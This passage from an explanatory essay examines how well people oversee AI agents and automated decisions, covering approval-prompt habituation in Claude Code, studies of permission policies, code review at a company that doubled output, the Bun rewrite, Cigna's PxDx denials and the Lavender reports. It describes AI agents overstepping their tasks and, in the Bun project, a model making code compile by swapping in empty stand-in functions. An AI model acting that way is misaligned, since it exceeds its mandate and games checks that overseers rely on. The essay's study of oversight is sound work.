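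Anthropic doesn't mention a time limit or report how long testers took to answer, so the result doesn't show how much hurrying worsens decisions. Testers may still have hurried to finish a paid session.

Repetition may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. The announcement doesn't specify whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing the command may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking through faster from the start.

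Testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, so habituation within the session can't explain most of the misses either. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may already have had the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work.

### Other evidence on warnings and approvals

People were clicking through warnings and consent requests without reading them long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of this. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought when it looks like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions an Android app requested during installation. But Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of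 browser warnings found that how well the warnings worked depended strongly on their design, so people don't inevitably ignore them.

Two small independent experiments from 2026 tested approval prompts for AI agents, though neither hid one dangerous request among dozens of harmless ones. In the first, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 each saw a different amount of information.

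| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient was correct, but the agent had copied the full invoice data into the file several steps earlier. Reading a short description carefully would not reveal that, so some of the approvals in the first row came from missing information rather than carelessness.

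People who got more information approved fewer unsafe requests but took longer. The last display seems to be a partial exception, because people were about five seconds faster with it than with the log and approved fewer unsafe requests. But the groups were small, and the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two displays could be due to chance.

Even with the shortest prompt, people in Hossain and colleagues' study rejected 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. This may be partly because their study had a much higher share of unsafe requests, but the tasks and participants also differed. They expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

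Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. They approved about 73% of all requests, far below the 97% in Claude Code, but a lower rate is expected when more than a third of the requests are questionable.

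Going beyond the task isn't always harmful. Of the people asked about every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some people may have welcomed the phone call, so approving it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Reviews of finished code also provide evidence of change over time. Among 400 repeat reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), approval of code written by AI agents rose by 14.5 percentage points as the reviewers gained experience.

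### Fewer and larger decisions

Anthropic's figures suggest that sending fewer prompts, so that users tire less, would help only up to a point. Suppose a session has 200 prompts, and the user catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% among the rest. If harmful requests are equally likely at any time, the user catches 8% overall. Cutting the session to 50 prompts would raise this to 17%, but the user would still miss five in six harmful requests.

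Yan's experiment showed no sign that fewer prompts alone led people to block more actions that went beyond the task. For one group, a language model approved eight routine actions, so people answered prompts only for the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the task. They spent about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 seconds for people who answered all 18, but blocked a slightly smaller share of those seven (53.9%). They may have taken longer only because the model had already removed many of the easy decisions.

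A third group set standing rules in advance and did worse. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask". The rules reduced the number of prompts to 10.9 on average, but people approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. Those who objected most to an action may already have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because this group also blocked less overreach in total, at about 40%.

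People can also approve a plan before the agent starts, or check its work at milestones. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for adjusting how often agents check in, surveyed 21 experienced users and found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions reviewing plans before the agent carries them out.

A plan gives the user the context that a single command lacks, and reading one plan for two minutes takes less time than reading 20 prompts for 15 seconds each. But neither the survey nor the 39% rejection rate shows that people catch more harmful actions by reviewing plans. Researchers could test this by inserting a dangerous step into some plans and the equivalent command into some prompts. Even a sound plan wouldn't prevent every mistake, because an agent told to "clean up old files" might still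 choose the wrong ones.

### Automated screening

Software can check every action without getting tired, and auto mode's 89% block rate stayed about the same however long the session had lasted. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised it only to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands (5%) that auto mode missed. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, which suggests that the ones it missed were harder for people too.

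The 89% applies only to the commands that Anthropic chose. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic said then that the change was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Willison (2026) responds in a blog post with the same title as the company's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode still missed. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attacks hidden in material an agent reads.

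Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the experiment was, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

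The number of harmful actions that get through depends partly on whether the software blocks the actions it flags or refers them to a person. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the software flags nine of those and four harmless ones. If it blocks all 13, one harmful action gets through. If it refers them to a person who catches 60% of the harmful ones, between four and five get through, although the person can also approve the harmless ones. If it referred all 1,000 actions and the person caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, between eight and nine would get through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires, in which sending more actions for approval can make the system less safe. It didn't test real reviewers.

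Some users have replaced approval with monitoring. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting an agent can't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email, but it can prevent further mistakes.

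### Human review for high stakes

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, such as changes to the systems that run a live service. Asking people to review only these changes would leave fewer prompts and give them a better reason to read each one. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said they already looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

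The experiment gives some reason to doubt that this is enough, because most testers approved the planted commands even though they were clearly dangerous. However, those commands came in a stream of routine prompts, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. No experiment here has measured how well people do when they see only a few high-stakes requests, have time to check them and would suffer from a mistake.

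An employer could plant incorrect requests to test whether reviewers catch them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, with a block that prevents the planted action from taking effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly proposes planting known errors to detect when a person's judgment is getting worse.

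Such a test needs many planted requests to estimate reliably how often one person catches harmful ones. If a reviewer catches five out of ten, their true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. With 100 planted requests and 50 caught, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%. But planting that many would also make harmful requests more common, so the reviewer might be more alert than on a normal day.

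## Workplaces where machine output outpaces human review

A coding agent's user answers one stream of approval prompts, but an employer decides how much work arrives and how many people check it. The average time available for each item is:

time per item = reviewer hours / number of items

If five reviewers each have two hours a day, they can spend 20 minutes on each of 30 daily code changes. If AI doubles the number of changes and the team stays the same size, the reviewers can halve the time for each change, let a backlog form, or leave some changes unread.

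The table shows what would happen under each choice over 100 working days if 5% of changes were faulty and reviewers caught 80% of the faults they looked for in a 20-minute review and 60% in a 10-minute review.

| Policy | Changes dealt with | Faulty changes let through |
|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 3,000 | 30 |
| Ten minutes for every change | 6,000 | 120 |
| 20 minutes each, and the rest wait | 3,000 | 30 |
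| 20 minutes for a random half, none for the rest | 6,000 | 180 |
| 20 minutes for the riskier half, none for the rest | 6,000 | 84 |

The last row assumes that the riskier half contains 90% of the faults. Reading half the changes carefully is better than hurrying through all of them only with a ranking that good. The third policy keeps quality the same but leaves 3,000 changes waiting for review.

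Delays begin before reviewers are fully occupied, because work arrives unevenly. If a reviewer takes 20 minutes per change on average and is busy for a share u of the day, the average wait under a standard queueing formula is 20 × u/(1 − u) minutes. That is 20 minutes for a reviewer who is busy half the time, three hours at 90% and more than six hours at 95%.

### A company that doubled its output

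*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

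Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number per reviewer about doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer probably had more than twice as much to read.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The human figures and the growth in volume together show roughly where the extra work went, for every 100 pull requests at the start.

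| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Nearly all the other added pull requests were either approved without comment or received no human review. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to criticise, but the company's records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

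The study found that, after the mandate, pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. That time includes all the hours when nobody was looking at the change, so it can rise even while reviewers spend less time reading.

Among pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 at the peak and about 73 in 2026. Delays across the company eased mainly because more pull requests went through without a human comment.

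### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because more lenient reviewers would let more faulty code through without lowering the rate. Reverts are a better measure, but they happen only when someone notices a fault and decides to remove the whole change.

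In a hypothetical 1,000 changes, 60 are faulty and reviewers catch 20. If a quarter of the remaining 40 are reverted, the revert rate is 1%. If reviewers catch only five, 55 faults get through and the revert rate rises to about 1.4%. Fifteen more faults reach users, but only about four more changes are reverted, and a shift towards safer changes could easily hide that increase.

In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers started no more bug fixes relative to new features than they did after other changes. This suggests that AI-authored changes didn't cause a surge in urgent repairs. But at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

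He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, and the data support that. The AI reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for. But faults that take months to appear, such as security holes or code that is hard to change, could have accumulated without affecting these figures.

### Other evidence on review load

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of developers with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

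AI can also help with reviewing. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said it improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up. Overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit. The same paper describes a company, StrongDM, that instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

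Lower review rates for AI-written code partly reflect who submits it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people with low review rates accounted for most of it.

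Review rates were lowest, at under 30%, for a group called "fleet operators" in the paper. But people had reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so comparing the group with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of AI. The group's own review rate still fell a lot after early 2024.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code won approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, even though a reviewer has more reason to check a stranger's work. Small or simple changes could explain some of this.

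Studies of the code itself have had mixed results. In research cited by He and colleagues, open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, sped up for a while but ended up with more complex code. In a controlled experiment they also cite, developers found code written with AI no harder to maintain. Neither result isolates the effect of hurried review.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

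*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which reading every line was never realistic. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and used an AI model to translate its 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. That is about 100 lines a minute over eight-hour days. He was the only engineer supervising up to 64 copies of the model at a time. The finished change added just over a million lines, which would take about a year of full-time work to read once at 500 lines an hour.

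Sumner relied mainly on checks that a machine could run. Bun already had a large set of tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. The tests made over a million checks on each main operating system. Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed all the tests, and he confirmed that none had been skipped. The Rust compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in the old version.

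Before the code reached those tests, at least two other copies of the model reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Separating writing from reviewing removes one source of bias, but copies of one model may still miss the same mistakes.

Sumner spent much of his time on the process. He read the translation guide, tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448, and watched the output for recurring problems. When the model made code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, he changed the instructions instead of repairing each function by hand. He read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, but not all of it.

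The new version had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction inside a check ran in every version of the Zig program, but the Rust compiler removed it from the version for users. A person skimming the two files side by side could easily have missed that too.

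Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model. A count of known regressions also leaves out undiscovered ones. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Anthropic was shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code, which shows that the program works well enough for wide use, but not how many faults it has.

The project was also unusually easy to check because the old program provided the right answer for almost any test. A refund claim or a medical bill has no earlier version to compare it with, so an employer who wants to replace human reading in the same way first needs another reliable way to identify errors.

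### Cigna's denials in batches

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents. Former employees described the process anonymously, and one said a doctor could sign off a batch of 50 in about ten seconds.

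The system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), was a matching algorithm over a decade old, not a modern AI model. It compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Claims that didn't match went to a doctor. According to the former employees, doctors signed the denials in batches without opening any patient files. The 1.2 seconds is therefore an average over batches, not the time a doctor spent looking at each claim.

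The number of denials alone makes individual review implausible. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, according to the company's records. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. A spokesperson told Becker's that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool. In its formal reply to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

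That lawsuit has not yet established what happened. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx, and dismissed those plaintiffs' challenges to its use. According to Mondaq, the court also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, but allowed the plaintiffs to continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to patients. The court rejected Cigna's argument that it had discretion to use an algorithm, because the plans said a "medical director" would decide what was medically necessary.

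As Courthouse News explains, a judge at this stage decides whether claims are plausible, not whether they are true. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) showed that they were still exchanging evidence in August 2026. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent three million people.

Nobody has published an error rate for PxDx. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that about 80% of the denials that Cigna customers appealed were overturned. But a congressional letter that ProPublica quoted gave an 80% figure for a different process, in which patients ask for approval before treatment, and suggested only that it might be "illustrative" of PxDx.

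Even an accurate success rate for appeals is little evidence of how many unappealed denials were wrong. If 5% of patients appealed a PxDx denial, as Cigna expected, and 80% of them won, four in every 100 denials would have proved wrong and one right. Nobody would have checked the other 95, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. In it, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender as an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, whom the army could then bomb. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and approved dozens a day.

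The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Because the officers are anonymous, their account is hard for outsiders to check, and the reported times remain contested.

Abraham's sources also said that an internal check of several hundred targets had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. That figure, if accurate, doesn't include the errors that hurried review added. Checking that a target is a man could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a man who wasn't a militant.

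If the accounts from Cigna and Gaza are right, organisations sometimes approve serious decisions within seconds. To measure how many errors this pace causes, qualified people would have to review a random sample of the same cases with enough time, and their decisions would have to be compared with the original ones. Neither set of reports includes such a comparison.

### Why fast approval suits an organisation

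Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, so the number of cases doesn't by itself explain the officer's pace. His colleagues described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. The software company set a target for merged pull requests, regardless of how carefully anyone had reviewed them. Both measures reward completed cases and don't penalise errors, which favours haste in the reward-rate model.

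The effort each answer takes also matters. US patent examiners with fewer hours granted more patents, because a refusal takes more work. At Cigna, the same pressure first led to approvals. Reviewing and refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company paid many small claims without looking at them. PxDx made refusing cheap, and the pressure then led to denials. Before Cigna added one nerve test to the PxDx list, it estimated that it would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which was too little to justify a full review of each one.

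Liability can change this calculation if the organisation has to pay for its mistakes. Suppose an insurer denies 100 claims for $200 each, ten of them wrongly. A proper review costs $20 per claim and catches all ten errors. The insurer would spend $2,000 on reviews and another $2,000 paying the ten valid claims. Without reviews, if 5% of the wrongly refused patients appeal and win, it would pay an average of only $100.

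The reviews would be worthwhile only if the penalty for each wrongful denial exceeded $390, or $7,800 if the insurer paid only when a patient appealed. A rule that punishes errors may therefore do little to slow reviewers down when few people complain.

### What the law requires of reviewers' time

Oversight rules usually specify who must decide and what they must consider, but not how long they should take. In California, only a licensed physician who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues can issue a denial on grounds of medical necessity, and state regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when evaluating cases, but none of these rules sets a minimum review time.

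State insurance laws may prohibit decisions made in seconds. A former California insurance commissioner told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that spending only seconds on medical records complied with the law. Maryland's regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's requirements.

The European Union's AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk systems can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Organisations that use these systems must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time for review, but the Act sets no minimum.

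A fixed minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but a reviewer could evade it by leaving a case open on the screen without reading it. He and his colleagues instead recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The company then at least chooses deliberately what goes unread, and can assign reviewers to the changes where a mistake would do the most harm.
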